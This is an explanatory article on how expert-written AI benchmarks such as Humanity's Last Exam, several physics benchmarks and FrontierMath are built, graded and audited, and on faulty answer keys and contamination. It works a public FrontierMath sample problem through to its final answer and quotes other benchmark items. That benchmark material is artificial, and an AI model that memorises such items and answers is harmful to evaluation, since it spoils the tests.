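# Testing AI in biology and mathematics with expert-made evaluations, and what the results mean

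## What an expert-made evaluation is and what would make its results meaningful

An expert-made evaluation is a test of AI systems in which domain experts, people with research training in a field, write and check the tasks and judge the answers. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading, used to compare several systems. The systems are usually large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes with extra software around them.

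Experts improve an evaluation's questions and marking, but their time is expensive, which keeps the tests small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and attorneys annotated at an estimated cost of $2 million. Specialised benchmarks tend to hold tens or hundreds of questions, while general-knowledge benchmarks often hold thousands.

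### What the experts do

Experts write the tasks, and other experts check them. *LifeSciBench*, a biology benchmark by Liu, Ho and colleagues, recruited 173 scientists with doctorates and at least two years in industry to write its tasks. For *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, at least two reviewers with PhDs and three years of working experience rated each task. The benchmark kept only tasks in the top two grades for relevance, soundness, accuracy of marking and overall quality. Of 647 candidate tasks for *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, only 98 passed automated checks and cross-review by independent experts, which suggests that writing a usable test question is hard even for people who work in the field.

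Next the organisers remove tasks that are too easy, usually by trying them on current models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe this process for Humanity's Last Exam, in which more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human review cut those to 2,500. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report dropping two candidate problems after a model found published results that nearly gave the answer. When organisers choose questions because earlier models failed them, scores are low partly because of that choice, so a score of 5% does not show that a system knows 5% of the field.

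Whoever runs the evaluation must also decide how long a system gets, which tools it may use, whether it can search the web, and whether anyone answers its questions. Abouzaid and colleagues allowed 24 hours and no further interaction, and ran every system themselves. Liu and colleagues allowed unrestricted browsing. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, the mathematics testing platform they run. They let models write and run code but block the internet because their questions come from public papers. They report that prompts, tool limits and failed connections can all change a score substantially.

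After grading the model's answers, evaluators should in principle measure an expert baseline, which is the score that human experts get on the same tasks under stated conditions. The conditions need to be stated because a biologist with an hour and no reference books sets a different standard from one with a week and a library. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that 32.4% of them included a comparison with a human baseline. Expense is probably one reason many benchmarks lack one, because a baseline needs a fresh group of experts who have not seen the questions.

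### Five ways to decide that an answer is right

An answer's ground truth is whatever makes it correct, such as a proof, a known property of a sample, or the outcome of an experiment. Graders determine it in five ways.

The cheapest way to grade an answer is to match it against an answer key, a list of reference answers. For example, one question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the number of paired tendons that a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Experts do nearly all their work before the test. Afterwards a model grader, an AI model that marks other models' answers, can compare the answers with the key. On MathArena's final-answer questions, the model grader gives the correct mark on 99.65% of responses, and a monthly edition takes about $100 of model calls and one day of human review. The weakness of this method is that a system can reach the right number through faulty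 reasoning or by guessing.

Much of biology has no single correct number to check an answer against, so testers use a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. In one LifeSciBench task, the system receives gene-activity data from a slide of cervical cancer tissue and earns ten points for noting that none of the clusters of spots consists of immune cells. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. Liu and colleagues needed about 25 criteria per task. *LifeSearch* (2026), a rubric-graded benchmark on everyday and professional topics, took more than 4,500 hours of human annotation for 203 tasks, or about 22 hours each.

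When the answer is a whole argument, a referee can read it from start to finish and judge it as a journal reviewer would. One problem in the test by Abouzaid and colleagues asks for a proof or disproof that a certain randomly disturbed heat equation has at most one statistical steady state. Thirty mathematicians refereed 39 solutions around a two-day meeting, with two or three referees for each solution. If all thirty stayed for both days, that comes to about a day and a half of expert time per solution. A wrong proof takes as long to read as a right one, and often longer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, notes that the project's next round could give incorrect solutions negative marks and a blank page zero.

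Referees also disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a search of that set for solutions with an undisputed verdict. The search excluded one system's error-ridden output, and the referees agreed on sixteen of the roughly thirty solutions that remained.

A formal proof removes that problem. The prover writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks each one. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, written with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a referee to check by hand. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that an independent checker took about 28 minutes to go through all of it.

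Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria for trusting the result. The first is that specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and the others are that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the checkers accept the proof. Fukui (2026), writing as an outsider to mathematics in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, argues that expert judgement shifts to choosing the statement beforehand and understanding the proof afterwards. For a benchmark, choosing statements is the work that recurs. It also narrows the test, since Dekoninck and colleagues keep only results with concise statements and proofs that someone could reasonably write in Lean.

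The last way is to run an experiment. For example, a system proposes a protein that should bind to a virus, and a laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it binds. This can take weeks of skilled lab work and money for materials, and a failure may come from how the experiment was carried out rather than from the idea. But it is the only one of the five ways that can settle a question whose answer nobody yet knows or can prove on paper.

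The method of grading affects what a test measures. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gets 90.4% on MathArena's October final-answer questions and 35.8% on its September formal proofs, which are written in Lean. Both sets come from recent research papers, so either score could be described as showing how good the model is at research mathematics. The gap does not mean that the model guesses most of its final answers, because the questions differ and writing Lean is a separate skill.

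### Contamination, saturation and harnesses

Contamination occurs when the data a model learned from includes a task or its solution, so that the model's score measures memory. This can happen without bad faith, because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and benchmarks are often public. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

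Organisers can guard against leaked answers by holding some questions back, as Humanity's Last Exam does, or by using unpublished results. MathArena builds most of its tests from new papers every month and retires each edition after three months. Its team also compares a model's scores on editions from before and after the model's release. These scores are almost always very consistent, which is decent evidence that leaked answers are not inflating the results.

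A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and this happens quickly. One MathArena test gives models false claims to prove and awards credit for declining. It was the platform's hardest test when it appeared in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since saturated that version. Over about a year, the top model's estimated performance across the platform's current tests rose from just under 20% to 80.6%. Organisers respond by making the questions harder, so scores from spring and autumn may not be comparable even when the benchmark's name is the same.

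A harness is software that splits up a task, calls a model many times and checks its work. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together. How much the harness adds seems to depend on its purpose. Abouzaid and colleagues found that academic teams could build harnesses that did better at mathematics than the underlying models alone, at substantial cost. On MathArena, where each model's harness is a general-purpose coding tool, the choice of harness made little difference overall.

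### What a score out of ten can tell

If a system solves 6 out of 10 problems, its score is 60%. But those ten problems are a sample from a much larger set that the experts could have written, and the system might have scored higher or lower on another ten. The sampling error is the difference between its score on the sample and the share of the larger set it would solve.

A 95% confidence interval puts a range on it. The Wilson interval, which behaves well on small samples, asks of every possible true success rate whether 6 out of 10 would be a reasonably unsurprising result, and keeps the rates that pass. With 1.96 as the usual multiplier for 95%, and 3.84 as its square:

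- centre: (6 + 3.84/2) ÷ (10 + 3.84) = 0.57
- half-width: 1.96 × √(10 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 3.84/4) ÷ (10 + 3.84) = 0.26

The interval runs from roughly 31% to 83%. The same 60% score would give an interval of about 50% to 69% on 100 problems and about 57% to 63% on 1,000.

The more familiar textbook formula, based on the central limit theorem, is unreliable on small tests. If a system solves 10 out of 10 questions, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the true rate is certainly 100%, while Wilson gives about 72% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and found that the textbook intervals were too narrow at every size. Even at 100 questions, intervals meant to capture the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

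A small test is even less reliable for comparing two systems than for scoring one. Suppose one system solves 6 of 10 problems and a second solves 9. If those fifteen correct answers were divided at random between two systems with ten problems each, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten. Giving both systems the same problems usually helps, as Bowyer and colleagues explain, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both and its difficulty cancels out. But even if the second system solves everything the first did plus three more, the whole difference rests on those three problems, and three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. A lead of one or two problems on a ten-problem test is almost no evidence of which system is better. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare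 results.

More questions shrink this error and no other. A thousand questions with a faulty answer key give a precise wrong number.

### Five conditions for a meaningful result

For a score to show that a system has become more useful for research, five things need to hold.

1. The marking is right. Correct answers earn credit and wrong ones do not, which takes a sound key, rubric or formal statement and a grader who applies it properly.
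2. The tasks are new to the system, so that the score reflects working something out and not recalling it.
3. A human comparison exists. This can be an expert baseline, or a measurement of uplift: how much better people do a task with the AI system than without it.
4. The tasks resemble research, including its messy inputs and vague instructions.
5. The score predicts something outside the test, such as whether scientists who use the system get more done.

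Psychologists, who have studied tests for much longer than AI researchers have, would treat all of this as part of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They call a test's resemblance to real settings ecological validity and its ability to predict outcomes predictive validity.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. Benchmarks can get closer to real work by collecting tasks instead of inventing them. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific AI agents, singles out *BenchBench-Protocol* for recovering its tasks from edits that scientists had made to published protocols. But even tasks taken from real work don't test the ability to decide what is worth doing, which is a good part of research, because someone has already made that decision.

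It is harder to show that test scores predict research ability, and agreement between tests can be mistaken for evidence that they do. Dekoninck and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95, across 28 models, between their final-answer scores and scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark written by human experts. That is good evidence that the two tests measure the same thing, but that thing may not be research ability. In a test closer to research, the same team gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to find a topic and write a post for the MathArena blog. Sol, the top scorer on their mathematics tests, wrote a technically strong post that a general reader could not follow. Anthropic's Opus wrote the only very relevant post with new insights, and it still needed editing. The best post therefore did not come from the model with the highest test scores, but four posts and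 three reviewers are too few to conclude much.

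## Humanity's Last Exam and the checking of its answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions in more than a hundred subjects. Each question has a single short answer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, released the exam in January 2025, and *Nature* published the paper about it a year later. Researchers use it widely to compare models.

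Humanity's Last Exam is also an unusually good case for studying answer keys, because at least four groups, including the exam's own makers, have rechecked parts of it. They dispute about 15% to 43% of the questions, depending on the subject and on what counts as a fault.

### GPQA and the scores so far

The exam's forerunner is GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), for which scientists with PhDs wrote questions that a web search would not readily answer. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. That figure is probably out of date and too low. The new exam's makers already cite GPQA as an example of how quickly models can master a test.

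The makers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that models would fail, and at first models failed most of them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports scores of 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.0% for its o1. GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3%. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which describes an AI agent for theoretical physics, reports that by May 2026 the best models all scored between 25% and 45%.

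*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got about 47% of the exam's text-only physics questions right, according to the original answer key. The *Nature* paper gives no expert baseline, so none of these scores measures how far a model is from the people who work in a field.

### Building the exam

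Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made anyone with an accepted question a co-author of the paper. Mathematics makes up 41% of the final set, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for an exact word, number or formula. Contributors also had to send in a rationale, a worked explanation of why the answer is right.

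Several leading models of the day, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted each question before it could be submitted. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since a model can guess. About 13,000 questions passed. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then read each one and helped its writer tighten the wording. That left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set.

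The exam's makers asked reviewers to judge whether each question met the guidelines, but did not expect them to verify the rationale for each answer in full, because so many questions were highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question. For many questions, then, the main evidence that the answer was right was the question writer's own claim, and the writer could win a prize only if the models gave a different answer.

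### Why the filter collects wrong answers

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. The models solve 80% of the 950 correctly keyed questions, so the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. All 50 faulty questions stay in, because a model that works out the true answer to one is marked wrong. The final set has 240 questions, and about 21% of them have a wrong key, up from 5% of those submitted.

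More generally, if a share *e* of the submitted questions is faulty and the models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

*e* ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*))

When *e* is 5%, about 10% of the remaining questions are faulty if models solve half of the sound ones, and more than half are faulty if models solve 95%. The faulty share therefore rises as models improve, even if contributors are just as careful.

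The example simplifies what happened. Models sometimes match a wrong answer key, by making the author's mistake or by guessing, and human review after the filter removes some faulty questions. If reviewers caught half of the 50 faulty questions, the faulty share would fall to about 12%. But retries could raise it. Contributors could change a question and try again, and the 70,000 attempts behind those 13,000 questions suggest that many did. An author who keeps adjusting a question until the models miss it may well stop at a version that the models answer correctly but the author's key marks wrong.

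The same thing happens when a better model takes the finished test. Suppose a new model can solve 90% of the 190 sound questions, which is 171. Its score is 171 out of 240, or 71%, and even a perfect solver would get only 79%. Of the new model's 69 answers marked wrong, 50 are on flawed questions. Most of the errors recorded for a strong model on such a test are therefore probably errors in the test itself.

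### The FutureHouse audit and the makers' reply

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published the first large outside check of the exam's answers in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, using independent subject experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on how one read the question. The Decoder puts the contradicted share at about 29% and notes that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

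If published research conflicts with an answer in the exam's key, that is good evidence that the answer is wrong, but not proof. Papers can be mistaken, and an AI agent can misread them or miss a relevant one.

The exam's makers addressed these points in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They had several experts peer-review each question in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, and found that the experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of the questions. When they instead counted a question as faulty if a single reviewer objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to what FutureHouse had found. In several cases, one reviewer knew of decisive evidence that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper.

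The makers also objected that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search will not find. They added that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but outside reviewers looked for support for the answer as if the question were open-ended.

The point about several reviewers is strong and accounts for most of the gap between the two figures, though 18% is still nearly one question in five. The appeal to unpublished experience is weaker, because an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor basis for marking anyone else wrong.

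The makers also estimated the disagreement rate for the whole exam. Before release they ran two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from top American universities solved the questions in full. The auditors, organisers and original question writers then discussed each flagged error until they agreed. The first audit identified common kinds of imprecise question, and the makers removed or revised others like them. After the second, they put the disagreement rate for the public set at 15.4%. With a sample of 200, the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 21%. The makers say this is in line with other well-known machine learning benchmarks. That comparison is fair, though the disagreement rate mattered less when the best models scored 8%.

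The organisers have since revised the exam. The first preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes 3,000 questions. After release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where that helped. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those that were easy to look up. According to Scale AI, the corrections and removals reduced the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500. The organisers also plan a continually updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models score so high that faults in the exam hide any further progress.

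Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, runs its own refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, called HLE-Diamond. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge.

### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tried to check and repair the whole exam in two stages. Most of the experts they hired had a master's degree or a PhD.

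In the first stage, outside experts judged each question's wording, answer and rationale. Several AI models also attempted the question eight times each, to flag questions where strong models consistently disagreed with the answer key. In-house experts then passed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes.

In the second stage, two independent teams each proposed a repair for questions that looked fixable, and an in-house expert chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were left unsettled, usually because the experts disagreed or the question needed a specialist the team did not have.

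Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the rationale, which has no effect on a model's score, so the sound share of the exam is larger than the 27% those numbers might suggest. Changes in models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the text-only questions changed in this way, and 10 points on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only questions, and most of the other models' results imply the same share. This is higher than the exam makers' 15.4% and not far from FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

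Many of the original answers that the experts corrected were plainly wrong. One medical question was about the location of brain damage in a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The original answer was the reticular formation, and the experts changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve's control centre is. Of the faulty biology and medicine answers that Zhai and colleagues classified, 97% were incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

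On the repaired exam, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2's from 33.4% to 43.3%. The order of the seven models in the results table stayed the same. The original exam had therefore identified the best model correctly, but it was a much less accurate measure of how good the models were.

The repaired questions were also easier than the rest. xAI's Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right but only 29% of the full text-only set. Every model in the table shows the same pattern, though for Gemini 3 Pro the gap is under one point. The filtering arithmetic gives reason to expect this, because a sound question had to be hard to pass the filter, while a quite ordinary question could pass if its key was wrong.

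Another possible explanation is that models' earlier answers, which the repair teams had as supporting evidence, swayed the experts. If so, the new keys would favour models whether or not the models were right. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to people, which limits this risk but does not rule it out. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, one of which is in the results table, but Qwen gained no more than its competitors.

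### Physicists re-grade the physics questions

Physicists who used the latest models in their work found them very capable, yet the models scored low on leading physics benchmarks. This mismatch led Ansari and colleagues to audit six benchmarks. Nearly all of the team are faculty members and graduate researchers at Yale, and two work at Jump Trading, a trading firm that helped fund the study.

The team excluded the exam's 28 physics questions with images and gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the remaining 202. Physics PhD students reviewed the 98 questions that the model failed on every attempt. Each student saw the question, the official answer, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. The student then attributed the failure to the benchmark if the question or official answer was defective, to the grader if a correct answer had been marked wrong, or to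 the model.

The students attributed 86 of the 98 failures (88%) to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. One question, for example, asks for (1 − cos *θ*₁₄) ÷ (1 − cos *θ*₃₄), where the angles are those between pairs of stars. The model correctly answered 2 − √2. The official answer was negative, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. Its author had set up the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the last line.

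Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions from the exam and three other benchmarks that the team audited in this way, and they gave different labels to 56 of them (29%). A third review settled each dispute. The other 54 questions had only one reviewer.

Thirteen of the disputes over the exam's questions were about whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. Even if all 13 had been decided against the model, it would have been at fault in at most 21 of the 98 cases, so the disputes do not change the main finding. A bigger worry is that all the reviewers read an AI's opinion first, which could have led them all to the same mistake.

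The labels also favoured the model, because the students blamed the benchmark whenever a question was defective, even if the model's answer was also wrong. The figure of 86 therefore counts defective questions, some of which the model may also have answered wrongly.

| Benchmark | Questions before → after | Benchmark at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before → after |
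|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics take their problems from exercises and examinations or resemble benchmarks that do. In two of them, the main problem was the grading. PHYBench's grading program compares the form of two formulas, and it gave the model zero for writing a rope's tension as *P*/(3√6) when the key had √6*P*/18, which is equal. Over the first four benchmarks in the table, the reviewers attributed 57% of the 250 failures to the benchmark, 38% to the grader and 5% to the model.

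GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the exam's questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the team dropped 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run. Its average number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 out of 202 by the old key to about 91 out of 116 on the cleaned set.

Dropping defective questions is reasonable, but the team looked for defects only among the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed. If the model matched a wrong answer key on any of the 104 questions it passed, those answers still count as correct. This selection may also favor GPT-5.6-Sol over other models, which might have received credit for some of the dropped questions. The 86 defective questions are 43% of the physics set, but the true share could be higher because the team did not check the questions that the model passed.

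CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, gives a cleaner comparison. Specialists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The team used the same grader before and after the review, so the rise in the model's score from 61.0% to 87.2% comes almost entirely from better questions and answer keys.

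### CritPt

CritPt, pronounced "critical point", had the lowest scores of any well-known physics benchmark written by experts. The Decoder reports that more than 50 physicists from over 30 institutions built it from unpublished problems meant to resemble a capable graduate student's first independent project. It has 70 challenges, and a model must give its final answer as a number or formula that a program can check. Gemini 3 Pro led the early results with 9.1%. By May 2026 the top score was 30.6%, which Hugging Face took to mean that even the best models "don't get very far".

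The benchmark's official solutions are not public, which guards against contamination but makes the benchmark hard to audit. Ansari and colleagues could see neither the solutions nor which of a model's answers Artificial Analysis had marked wrong. Specialists therefore worked out their own solutions to 56 challenges, as many as the team had the people and expertise to cover. They found faults in 21, repaired 19 and dropped two. One challenge required the energy of a model magnet but did not specify which of two common conventions for electron spin to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

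GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 87.5% on the 54 remaining challenges, compared with the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis had reported for all 70. The repairs explain little of this difference. With the original wording and the Yale solutions, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges.

The 14 missing challenges can't explain the difference either, because the model would still have scored about 66% overall if it had failed all of them. The Yale team ran GPT-5.6-Sol inside a coding harness, so tools might have helped. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools and still went from 17.7% to 54.6% on the corrected set.

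That leaves the solutions and the marking. Either the official process rejects many correct answers, or the Yale process accepts many wrong ones. Ansari and colleagues believe the official process is at fault, partly because they had seen the graders of PHYBench and PRISM-Physics reject correct formulas. But in their own process, only one person reviewed each challenge, and that person could use AI tools, so some of the Yale solutions may contain the same mistakes as the models' answers.

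A separate check by Anthropic supports these findings. Experts corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements for the company, and its model Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% with those corrections. Anthropic benefits from a high score, and its check used a different model, grader and set of corrections. Still, two teams working separately got scores far above the public figures, and faulty marking in the original now seems the most likely reason. Settling the matter would require the official solutions and the marks for each question.

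### What the models still got wrong

Even after the six benchmarks were cleaned, GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two correct answers in four attempts on 45 questions, 19 of them from Humanity's Last Exam. Often it got the physics right but answered a slightly different question. One question asked for the sum of three numbers, which the model correctly worked out as 48, 16 and 128, but on all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead. In other cases it used a sound principle where the conditions for it did not hold. A scientist who relied on the model would need to watch for both kinds of error, which are hard to spot in a long derivation.

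High scores on the repaired questions did not carry over to research. Ansari and colleagues also tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using GPT models in harnesses like those that had succeeded on open mathematics conjectures. The agents fully solved none of the problems and made considerably less progress than such systems had made in mathematics.

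## FrontierMath: hard problems with answers a computer can check

FrontierMath is a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, each with an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. By the end of September 2026, one model had solved every private problem in the hardest tier.

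Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original problems, so part of the rise in scores comes from corrections to the questions and answer keys. Comparing scores from before and after the corrections gives a rough idea of how much.

### Four tiers of unpublished problems

More than 60 mathematicians helped create the benchmark, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) required every problem to be new and unpublished, with an answer that was an exact whole number or another definite object, such as a matrix or a formula. Problems also had to be "guessproof", meaning that anyone who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

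The first 300 problems fall into three tiers. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of an early PhD. Epoch AI added the 50 problems of Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them, typically by spending several weeks on a research project and then condensing the result into one question with a checkable answer. Tier 4 problems are therefore guaranteed to have a definite answer, while researchers often work on a question without knowing whether it has one.

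### A sample problem

One of the public samples defines a sequence of whole numbers that starts 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues by the rule

*a*ₙ = 198,130,309,625 *a*ₙ₋₁ + 354,973,292,077 *a*ₙ₋₂ − 427,761,277,677 *a*ₙ₋₃ + 370,639,957 *a*ₙ₋₄

The problem is to find the smallest prime number *p* that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence is *p*-adically continuous. In *p*-adic terms, two whole numbers are close if a high power of *p* divides their difference. For example, when *p* is 5, 1 and 126 are fairly close because they differ by 5³. The sequence is continuous if its terms are close whenever their positions are close enough.

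A solution goes like this:

1. Every term is a combination of the *n*th powers of four numbers, the roots of *x*⁴ − 198,130,309,625*x*³ − 354,973,292,077*x*² + 427,761,277,677*x* − 370,639,957.
2. The powers of a root vary continuously only if the root leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*, in a sense that extends to roots that are not whole numbers. All four roots must do this.
3. The polynomial must therefore equal (*x* − 1)⁴, which is *x*⁴ − 4*x*³ + 6*x*² − 4*x* + 1, apart from multiples of *p*.
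4. Comparing the last terms shows that *p* divides 370,639,958, which is 2 × 13 × 1,453 × 9,811. Comparing the *x*³ terms shows that *p* also divides 198,130,309,621, and of those four primes only 9,811 does. It passes the other two comparisons as well, so the answer is 9811.

To get this far, a system has to recall some number theory, recognize that it applies and calculate correctly, but it does not have to prove anything. A proof would need the most care at step 2, where it would have to rule out the possibility that the jumps from two badly behaved roots cancel out. A system that skipped this check would still submit 9811 and get the point. So would a system that wrote a program to try one prime after another until one seemed to work.

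Models do take such shortcuts. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems, and henry reports that those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not fully justified. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a different kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding an overlooked paper is a useful research skill, but the author had meant to test a different one.

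*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the short-answer format is the main reason models did better on FrontierMath than in the author's own tests. The organisers of First Proof, who have referees read whole solutions, also object to short-answer formats.

### Running the test

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason at length and run Python code, and it submits its answer as a short Python function that must finish within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The model can use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but it has to answer once it reaches 660,000. Epoch AI raised this budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens, so some of the earliest scores are probably a little low.

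Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems and computes scores on the rest. Because the scored problems are private, Epoch AI considers it fair to let models search the web, and has allowed this in some of its runs.

Technical failures can also lower a score. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and that most of the affected problems counted as wrong.

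To compare AI with humans, Epoch AI held a competition with cash prizes. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts at MIT attempted 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that teams solved 13% to 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Together, the teams solved 35%.

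The teams' results are a weak baseline for today's scores. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and most contestants faced problems outside their specialty. The competition left out Tier 4. It also took place before the audit, so some of the teams' correct answers may have counted as wrong.

### OpenAI's money and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and it commissioned and owns the first 300 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues state that OpenAI has the solutions to all of these except 50, which Epoch AI chose at random and withheld. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier result. Several mathematicians who had written problems then said they had not known about OpenAI's funding or its access. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but according to Digital Applied the agreement was only verbal.

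Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake. The contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

The dispute matters for the scores because OpenAI's access made contamination possible. OpenAI's figures were also hard to reproduce. In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI gave two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%. In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini scored 11%. The gap could have arisen without leaked answers, since OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better harness, and may have tested on a different set of 180 problems.

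The withheld problems allow a more direct check, because a model that had memorised answers should do better on the problems whose solutions its developer has.

| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
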